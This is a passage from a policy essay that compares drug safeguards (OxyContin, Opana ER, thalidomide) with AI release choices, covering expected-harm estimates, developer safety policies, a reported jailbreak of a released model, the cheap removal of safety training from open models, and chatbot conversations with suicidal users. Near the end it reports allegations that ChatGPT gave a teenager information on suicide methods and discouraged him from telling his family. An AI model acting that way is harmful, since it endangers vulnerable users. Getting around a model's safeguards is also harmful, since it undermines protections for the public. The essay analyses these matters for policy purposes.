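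Other restrictions on painkillers may also have helped shift deaths to illegal drugs. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments and the release of an abuse deterrent OxyContin formulation on opioid overdose fatalities in WV* concludes that falling shipments of prescription opioids may have contributed more to this shift in West Virginia than the new OxyContin pill did. The state may not be typical, because it had received large quantities of another opioid, hydrocodone.

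The evidence that some people switched to heroin is strong. The timing fits, the states with the most OxyContin misuse had the largest increases, and people in treatment said they had switched. Little evidence suggests that the new pill reduced total overdose deaths in its first few years. It is much less certain that the pill later caused tens of thousands of deaths a year. In September 2020, most members of an FDA advisory panel accepted that the new pill had reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin, but very few thought the evidence showed that it had reduced overdoses.

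### Opana ER

Besides heroin, another substitute was Opana ER, a slow-release opioid sold by the drug company Endo, which people could misuse in the same way as OxyContin. Its use roughly doubled in the 18 months after Purdue changed OxyContin. Graham and colleagues tracked shipments of both drugs and found that by January 2012 the increase equalled about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use. Opana ER replaced almost all of the lost OxyContin use in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but only about 3% in Maine and Hawaii.

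Endo acknowledged in late 2011 that some OxyContin misusers had moved to its drug, Opana ER, and in February 2012 it began shipping a version that was harder to crush. Total use of Opana ER soon fell back to its level before August 2010. Graham and colleagues found that heroin deaths then rose further in the states that had used the most Opana ER. They estimate that if misusers had not moved to Opana ER, growth in heroin deaths from 2009 to 2016 could have been as much as a third lower. That estimate is uncertain, because some of them might have gone straight to heroin instead.

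People who continued to misuse Opana ER could no longer snort it easily, but they could still dissolve and inject it. The FDA had seen this weakness before the new version went on sale and had refused some of the label claims Endo wanted. Sharing needles spreads blood-borne disease. In 2015 health officials found an HIV outbreak in Scott County, Indiana, a rural area that normally had fewer than five new cases a year. By November they had diagnosed 181 people, and nearly nine in ten of those interviewed said they had injected the drug in Opana ER. An ingredient in the new coating was also linked to a dangerous blood disorder in people who injected it.

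The new pill was only part of the cause. When the outbreak began, the county had no needle exchange and little HIV testing. The epidemiologists Gregg Gonsalves and Forrest Crawford later estimated that an earlier public health response could have prevented most of the infections. But a safeguard has to work where people use the product, and many rural counties had the same gaps.

In March 2017 the FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the new Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. In June the agency asked Endo to withdraw the drug, and Endo agreed in July. The FDA had never before sought to remove an opioid from sale because of the public health consequences of misuse. The drug still relieved pain for patients who swallowed it as directed, so it would probably have passed the lenient test in section 6(c). The FDA reached a different result because it also counted people who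 injected the drug. The decision was easier to defend because patients could switch to other opioids. But people who misused Opana ER could switch too, and by 2017 illegal fentanyl was common.

### Thalidomide

Another way to prevent harm is to leave a product unchanged and control who gets it. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in many countries gave thalidomide to pregnant women as a sedative and for nausea, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug. Researchers later found that thalidomide could treat a painful complication of leprosy, and the FDA approved it for that use in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 2006.

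Thalidomide was as dangerous to a fetus as before, so its manufacturer, Celgene, had to register every doctor who prescribed it, every pharmacy that dispensed it and every patient. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and normally use two forms of contraception. Pharmacies could supply only four weeks of pills at a time. Very few American women are known to have become pregnant while taking the drug under these rules. In Brazil, where doctors also used thalidomide for leprosy, babies were still born with defects, partly because patients shared their pills.

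These controls work largely because hardly anyone wants thalidomide for a forbidden purpose. Patients who understand the danger have good reason to cooperate, and there is almost no illegal market for the drug. Opioids are different because some patients sell their pills, and people who are addicted will look for another supply. The West Virginia study suggests that cutting the supply of prescription opioids can drive people to illegal ones. Developers that give a powerful AI model only to selected organisations also rely on controlling access, so they too need to consider how badly people without access want the model and what those people could use instead.

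Controlling access also burdens people who use the product properly. Thalidomide patients face repeated tests and paperwork while seriously ill. Access restrictions can also help a company keep out competitors. Mylan, a maker of generic drugs, accused Celgene of using the safety restrictions as an excuse not to sell it the samples it needed to develop a cheaper version. Celgene later settled the case.

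### What to check before adding a safeguard

Suppose 1,000 people misuse a pill and 1% of them die each year. A new version leads some to quit and others to switch to heroin, which kills 3% of its users a year at first and 6% once dealers add fentanyl.

| | Still misuse the pill | Quit | Switch to heroin | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pill | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| New pill, more people quit than switch | 600 | 300 | 100 | 9 |
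| New pill, equal numbers quit and switch | 600 | 200 | 200 | 12 |
| More people quit than switch, heroin with fentanyl | 600 | 300 | 100 | 12 |

In all three cases with the new pill, the manufacturer could truthfully report that 40% fewer people misused its product and 40% fewer died from it, but deaths from all drugs fall in only one case. When heroin is three times as deadly as the pill, more than two people must quit for each one who switches before the safeguard saves any lives. A maker should therefore find out which substitutes exist, how dangerous they are and how easily people can get them. Evans and his co-authors found the worst results where heroin was already common, so a test in a place with little heroin could have been badly misleading.

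Misusers also differ in how they respond. Someone who crushes a pill at a party may give up when it turns to gum, but a person with severe withdrawal symptoms will probably look for another drug. These *displaced users* need a safer alternative, and Graham and his co-authors recommend directing them to methadone and buprenorphine, opioids that doctors use to treat addiction. Purdue changed its pill without public notice, so clinics had no time to prepare for people who could no longer use the old one.

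A safeguard can also take away benefits from proper users. The new OxyContin largely avoided this, because it gave patients the same relief at the same price. Withdrawing Opana ER was harder on patients, since they lost the drug altogether. A safeguard that takes very little from proper users may be worth trying on weaker evidence, provided that somebody watches for substitution and can respond quickly.

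The *time horizon* can change the answer in either direction. In the example, the arrival of fentanyl turns a saving of one life a year into a loss of two. But a pill that is harder to misuse might also prevent some addictions, a benefit that would take years to appear. Powell and Pacula looked for this benefit in records of people entering treatment for the first time. They found no decline by 2017 in the states where the new pill should have mattered most, although people often enter treatment long after they become addicted.

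The timing of a safeguard also matters. If OxyContin had been hard to crush from 1996, far fewer people would have come to depend on crushing it, and fewer would have turned to heroin when they no longer could. By 2010, Purdue had to choose between keeping a pill that created new misusers and making a change that would push existing ones towards deadlier drugs. The evidence of substitution therefore does little to justify leaving an obvious safeguard out of a new product. Once many people already depend on the misuse, though, it is a strong reason to introduce the safeguard together with treatment and to keep counting deaths from every drug.

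## Choosing how to release a general-purpose AI model

The developer of a general-purpose AI model can redesign it or control who gets it, much as a drug company can with a pill. The developer can keep the model for its own staff, give it to organisations it has vetted, sell access over the internet with filters against dangerous requests, or publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Wider release usually brings more benefit and more misuse. The developer has to decide before the worst misuse has happened, whereas economists could judge the new OxyContin pill afterwards by counting overdose deaths.

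### Expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose estimating *expected harm*. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack, and for each kind they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by a success. Criminals attacked computers long before AI, so the harm without the model is the baseline, and they subtract it:

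extra harm = (N × P × h with the model) − (N × P × h without it)

They then multiply by a number for the form of release: 1 for ordinary access over the internet, less than 1 for restricted access, and 2 for open weights. Open weights get the highest number because people who have them can remove the safeguards and run as many copies as they can afford.

Anterola and colleagues consider attacks in which criminals lock a large company's computers and demand payment. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They also assume that if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, there would be 10% more attempts, and 60% of the extra attempts would succeed. The extra harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

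| Form of release | Multiplier for this attack | Extra harm from this attack | Extra harm from all ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted organisations only | 0.009 | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

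Most of these inputs are guesses. Other researchers estimated the baseline for all cybercrime, $500 billion a year, by combining surveys of victims with figures on security spending, and they thought the true number lay between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the attempts, success rates and costs for each of the ten kinds of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion. They also guessed the 10% rise in attempts and all the release multipliers, and they warn against basing a release decision on these guesses.

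Some evidence supports the 60% figure. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and the model completed the attack in six of ten runs. An earlier result was three in ten, and using that rate would halve the $12 billion. The test also used a simulated network, whereas a real company has staff defending its network.

The calculation leaves out any help the model gives to criminals who would have attacked anyway. If the model raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, the 50,000 existing attempts would cause another $20 billion of harm, more than all the new attempts combined.

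Anterola and colleagues are confident of one conclusion, that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion of extra harm a year anywhere in the range for the baseline. They took the $1 billion from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident rather than a year, and they acknowledge the mismatch. As a yearly limit, it is too low to be much use. On the same assumptions, public access to a weaker model that never completed the simulated attack would cause about $50 billion of harm a year, so a developer that followed the limit would have to withhold models that the public already uses.

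### Setting the benefits against the harm

Anterola and colleagues set the benefit to defenders at zero, so their figures cannot establish whether a model meets the net-harm standard. But we can use them to calculate how large the benefit would have to be. If public access adds $67.9 billion of harm to a baseline of $500 billion, the model breaks even once it helps defenders prevent about 14% of existing cybercrime. With open weights it would have to prevent 27%, and with access only for vetted organisations, less than 0.1%. Restricted access therefore needs very little benefit to justify it, but it also produces less, since fewer defenders have the model and people who want it for medicine, teaching or ordinary programming have to wait.

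Anterola and colleagues estimate that offsetting even three quarters of the harm from the simplest attacks, such as fraudulent emails, would leave $30.7 billion of extra harm. They consider defensive AI strongest against these attacks, though they cite no measurement for this. Their estimate covers only the harm that AI adds, but the same defences would also stop criminals who don't use AI.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

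Cybercrime happens constantly, so analysts have incidents to count. Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number for biological attacks because the evidence is too thin. A biological attack has several stages, and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. An AI model can supply the information that some stages mainly depend on, but it helps less with stages that depend mainly on materials and practical skill.

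Suppose an attacker has a 25% chance of getting through the stages that depend on information and a one in 10,000 chance of getting through the rest. The overall chance of success is one in 40,000. If a model raises the 25% to 100%, the overall chance becomes four times as high, at one in 10,000, though an attempt would still almost certainly fail.

Very small probabilities can decide the judgement when the possible loss is large enough. Suppose a model's medical advice saves 1,000 lives a year, but the model also adds one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people. The expected loss is 2,000 lives a year, so the model fails the net-harm standard. If the added chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 200 lives a year and the model passes easily, but no one could determine from existing evidence which of the two probabilities is right.

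The foreseeable-misuse standard has the same difficulty. Under Judge Hand's formula, a possible loss of 20 million lives makes almost any precaution reasonable.

Critics object that such calculations can also justify absurd conclusions. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a parody in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fantastic reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Similar reasoning could justify closing every university biology department, since one graduate in some enormous number might start a pandemic. It could also justify forbidding a developer to *withhold* a model, because the model might have helped scientists stop a natural pandemic.

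The objection works against probabilities that somebody has made up. It is much weaker against a chance of one in 10,000 a year, which is about the limit that American nuclear regulators set for serious damage to a reactor's core, because engineers can trace how that damage would happen and test the parts that would have to fail. A developer can likewise count a catastrophic risk when someone can describe the route to it and tests show that the model helps at a stage that would otherwise stop most attackers. The benefits of release should meet the same requirement, so that a speculative cure does not cancel out a danger that tests have shown.

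This can help a developer compare forms of release, even though it does not produce a precise number. If filters on biological questions would remove most of the danger while inconveniencing a few thousand researchers, they are worth having whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

### The developers' rules and two state laws

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, but the thresholds they wrote are hard to compare.

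Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy the company would have to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

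The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaces the old commitment with a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so, why. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk* (the risk a model adds to what other systems already make possible), the report also needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the directors.

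The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The objection is fair, because a promise to pause binds a company even when pausing is expensive, while a company that only has to explain its judgement can usually find an explanation. But the new policy is more open about the company's reasoning, and outsiders can check some of it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did so in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It saw confidential material and agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

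Anterola and colleagues compare Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. For example, a model reaches the "High" level for cyber risk if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold describes the resulting harm, "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model capable of serious attacks that few people could access could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

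California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by harm alone. The definition covers a model that materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't let a developer subtract lives saved, so a model that prevented 1,000 deaths and helped someone kill 60 people would still count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for much worse events. A footnote gives the examples of threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the legal definition to separate documents.

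| Rule | What it looks at | Baseline | Are benefits weighed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall risk that remains after safeguards | Other developers' models, if the board and trustees agree | Yes, in a published judgement |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | What the model can do | Tools available in 2021, for biological threats | Not in the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Extra expected harm | A world without generative AI, for cyber threats | Not in the threshold |
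| SB 53 and RAISE | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Sources other than AI models, in SB 53 | Not in the definition |

The state laws are less strict than their definition suggests. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but Anterola and colleagues point out that it penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own plan. A company with a vague plan is therefore less likely to be penalised than one with a precise plan.

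### When every developer uses the same argument

The net-harm standard measures harm against a baseline, which leads to the marginal-risk argument that a new model adds little harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cost $67.9 billion a year compared with a world without AI-assisted crime, but only $12 billion compared with a world where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is already public without filters.

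Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy gives a serious reason to think this way. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research.

But every developer can make this argument at the same time. Suppose three companies have each built a model that would help attackers. If one releases its model, attackers kill 90 people a year, and each further release adds five deaths a year. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds only five, since the other two will release anyway. All three release their models and 100 people die a year, but the companies have accepted responsibility for only 15 of those deaths between them.

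In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed cases like this and argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Under the net-harm standard, each of the three releases is acceptable when judged separately, but the three are unacceptable when judged together. The foreseeable-misuse standard avoids this problem because a company still has a duty to take reasonable care when its competitors are careless.

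The baseline can also creep upwards. If each of ten successive models is only 10% more dangerous than the one already on sale, each increase looks small, but the last model is 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. Fixing the baseline prevents this. OpenAI's biological threshold does so by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. SB 53 takes a similar approach, since it excuses a model for giving out publicly available information only if people can find it somewhere other than in another AI model.

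Anthropic's procedure makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use casually by requiring the company to state the absolute level of risk, compare its safeguards with its competitors', and report what it has done to encourage regulation. The company has also promised to meet a stricter standard, and to delay if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That promise covers only models powerful enough to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The board and the trustees can still approve a release on marginal-risk grounds when every other developer is using the same argument to justify its own releases.

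Only a rule that binds all the developers would remove the problem. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards for any model that can complete the whole simulated network attack within a fixed computing budget. To avoid relying on a lucky run, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the statistical method they chose, a single success always meets this requirement, so the rule needs a higher bar. It also needs an enforcer, and no public body currently has that job.

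In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also called for binding rules. His proposed law would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast developers advance. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei called this delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer considering only marginal risk would not have delayed, since competitors could use the six weeks to catch up.

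### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic could not yet make the marginal-risk argument for its new model, Mythos Preview. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had failed the simulated network attack in all ten runs. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

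At first, Anthropic gave the model only to eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

Anthropic's own policy did not require any of this. Anterola and colleagues note that the company had no threshold for cyber risk, having put off writing one in 2025 and then dropped the category in the February rewrite. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in two of ten runs. OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards and a trusted-access programme, as its framework required. Anthropic was thus the more cautious of the two despite having no threshold, but nothing would have stopped it from deciding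 differently.

The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. By the same date, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had confirmed fixes for 97, about 6%. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old, so the share has probably risen since. Even so, a net-harm calculation should count fixes rather than discoveries.

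Some of the findings were also less serious than you would expect from the totals. VulnCheck, a security company, describes one batch that included three false alarms, an ordinary bug and one real vulnerability. Anthropic used Claude itself to rate the flaws' severity. InfoQ (2026) gives a different count, with 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them high or critical. These doubts reduce the estimated benefit but do not come close to removing it, since several confirmed flaws are in software that runs on millions of machines.

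### Who was left out

The launch partners were mostly large American technology companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged in June that the first group underrepresented power, water, healthcare and communications. The company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many from these industries. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools.

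A small hospital left out of the programme is no worse off than before as long as attackers also lack the model, and it benefits when Microsoft or Apple repairs software it uses. Anthropic chose partners on roughly this basis, estimating that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital with its own old software gains much less, because nobody in the programme is checking that software.

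The harm comes later, when attackers get a similar model and the hospital has had no time to prepare. Anthropic expected many other developers to reach this level within six to twelve months of June 2026, and warned that they might release their models without safeguards. A published fix can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to turn a disclosed Windows flaw into a working attack. A developer that gives large companies a head start can limit this transfer of risk by using the time to help smaller organisations, for instance by paying for repairs to shared software.

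### From vetted access to public release

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released a successor. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* explains that the company offered one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, available to everyone, had safeguards against high-risk requests. Claude Mythos 5, available only to vetted defenders, had some of those safeguards removed. OpenAI had a similar arrangement for its own cyber models.

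On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Only a week later, it considered Fable 5's safeguards good enough. The decision was not careless, since testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, but the public had little way to judge what had changed.

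Three days after the release, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government appeared to have learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. InfoQ cites reports that Amazon's security team had alerted the White House.

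Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

If Anthropic's account is right, both standards support the company on this point, because the jailbreak added almost no harm and reasonable care does not require perfect safeguards. But Anthropic had the most to gain from this marginal-risk argument, which compares its model with others, and the government had not published its own evidence. A narrow jailbreak may also lead to a wider one. A brief suspension while experts checked would have been easier to defend if officials had explained their concern and followed a procedure set out in law, as Anthropic asked.

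Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the order, and users regained access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had first agreed to security commitments.

Anthropic has kept the two versions since then. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same split for the September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In October the company replaced its single list of partners with three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and in November it put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve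 safety*, 2026).

Whether a public version with safeguards passes the net-harm standard depends mostly on how well the safeguards work. Anterola and colleagues guess that ordinary filters still leave more than half the exposure of unfiltered access. Safeguards would have to reduce that share to 1.5% to keep the extra harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year. Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards are substantially more effective than any earlier ones, but that could mean anything between those two figures. Independent measurements of how often attackers get through would be more useful than another estimate of how dangerous the model is without safeguards.

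### Open weights

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in an evening because the model ran on computers that the company and its business partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw it this way, because people keep their copies. The developer also cannot see what they do with those copies, correct a faulty safeguard or refuse a dangerous customer.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from an open model made by Meta for less than $200. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts about biological threats out of a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge and performed just as well on unrelated tasks.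 It could still use such information if someone supplied it in a question. The method suits biology better than software security, since learning to write good code involves learning a lot about how code fails.

One argument for releasing a model openly is that it helps people whom a hosted model serves badly. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine how the model works inside, and a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software can use the model to search that software for flaws without passing anyone's vetting. Open models also limit the power of a few companies and their governments. In June 2026 a US government order cut off Fable 5's users worldwide for more than two weeks. Nobody could have done that to an open model. Its users can depend on it because nobody can take back the weights, which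 is also what makes open weights dangerous.

Defenders of openness can add that developers have exaggerated dangers before. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse, but published it that November after seeing no strong evidence of any. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the research on open models in 2024 and found too little evidence to say how much risk they add beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The same year, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for now.

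These conclusions were reasonable, but they concerned models that could not have taken over a simulated network. The best-documented misuse of open weights so far involves image generators, which people have altered to make sexual images of children and of real adults. Evidence of harm from computer attacks using open models is harder to find, partly because nobody can monitor how the models are used. A lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a hosted one.

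Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a determined misuser could do with them. Its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's best hosted model of the time, which was below the High threshold, and it went little further than open models that other developers had already released. This is a good test to require because it measures the model that attackers could make rather than the one the developer publishes. But it relies partly on marginal risk, so its soundness depends on the earlier releases it uses for comparison.

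A developer cannot undo an open release, so it should look for more than a positive expected value before choosing one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is fairly safe and would bring $10 billion in net benefits as open weights, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and would do $60 billion in net harm. The expected value of publishing the weights is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60, or $3 billion. Suppose also that hosting the model instead would bring only $8 billion if it is safe, but would let the developer withdraw a dangerous model after $5 billion of harm. The expected value of hosting is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 5, or $6.7 billion. The open release passes the net-harm standard, but hosting is worth more than twice as much, and the developer can still publish the weights later if the model proves safe.

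The figures are invented, and they would favour open release if hosting lost most of the benefit, if the danger were much smaller, or if attackers already had an equally capable open model. In that last case, withdrawing a hosted model would achieve little, and a developer would have a strong argument that publishing its weights adds little risk. The first developer to publish weights at a new level of capability cannot make that argument, and its decision permanently changes the baseline for later developers.

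## Judging chatbots and image generators

According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week to do things such as learn a skill or deal with a healthcare system. A few people have died by suicide after long conversations with it. This is concentrated harm, because it falls severely on a few people while very many gain a little. Image generators follow a similar pattern. Millions of people make pictures for fun, while some make sexual pictures of a classmate or colleague.

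With cars, an analyst can compare deaths caused with deaths prevented. It is much harder to weigh help with homework against a teenager's death, and no amount of data would show how much help would outweigh a death. For users in crisis, though, an analyst would again be comparing deaths caused with deaths prevented, because a chatbot might keep some people alive and contribute to the deaths of others.

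### Users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

The figure is uncertain because such conversations are rare and OpenAI has to accept some false alarms from its detection system. If only 0.05% of users were planning suicide, and the system caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users, it would flag about 0.145% of all users, close to OpenAI's figure. More than two thirds of those flags would be false alarms. The estimate could also be too low, since some people hide their plans.

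Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, guessed in a September 2025 interview that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died by suicide. He assumed that a tenth of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week used ChatGPT. His figure is a baseline, not a count of deaths that ChatGPT caused or failed to prevent. But if ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk for these people by just 2%, it would cause or prevent about 1,500 deaths a year.

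Some studies suggest that chatbots can help. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, far more than among people on a waiting list. But the trial had only 210 participants and excluded anyone actively suicidal, and staff monitored the conversations. In a survey published the same year, about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those found it helpful, though people can find advice helpful even when it is bad for them.

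The evidence of harm is also limited. Researchers at RAND put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, but all three were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The lead author, Ryan McBain, told Fortune (2025) that conversations which begin innocently "can evolve in various directions". His study tested single questions, so it could not measure how conversations evolve.

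In another 2025 experiment, by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it, though this may be because lonely people use it more. In 2026, Danish psychiatrists who had searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients reported that chatbots might have worsened the illness of 38, mostly by reinforcing delusions. Doctors rarely ask about chatbots, so the search probably missed many cases.

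None of this evidence gives a net figure. Trials leave out the people at greatest risk and are far too small to detect a change in deaths. Lawsuits identify some of the people who died, but they miss people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, who have no reason to sue. OpenAI reports that its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory responses about self-harm by 65%, and that the share of acceptable responses on a deliberately difficult test rose from 77% to 91%. These figures measure what the model wrote, not what users did afterwards, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

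OpenAI could do better by letting outside researchers compare users who received a new safeguard early with those who received it later, since companies often introduce updates in stages. It would first have to solve the serious privacy problems of linking conversations to health records.

### Refusing to discuss methods or refusing to talk

The choice of safeguard matters even without a net figure. The invented numbers below assume that a chatbot talks with a million people in crisis, saves one in 10,000 of them and contributes to the death of one in 50,000.

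| What the chatbot does | Deaths prevented | Deaths it contributes to | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks freely, including about methods | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Talks, refuses to discuss methods and urges human help | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| Ends every conversation about suicide | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing to discuss methods resembles safeguard A in the driving example, and ending every conversation resembles safeguard B. Someone with nobody else to talk to at four in the morning may take a sudden refusal as another rejection. But if chatbots save very few people, ending the conversation and giving a crisis line number would be the better design.

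A refusal might also send people elsewhere, just as some people switched to heroin after the new OxyContin pill came out. The comparison is weaker for suicide, because a crisis often passes, so a safeguard that only delays someone can still save a life. About nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how ill he was.

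The parents' main argument is about design. They say that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told the model to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". They allege that in February 2025 it also removed suicide from its list of disallowed content. Yet the company still had ChatGPT firmly refuse requests that infringed copyright. Its moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted a person.

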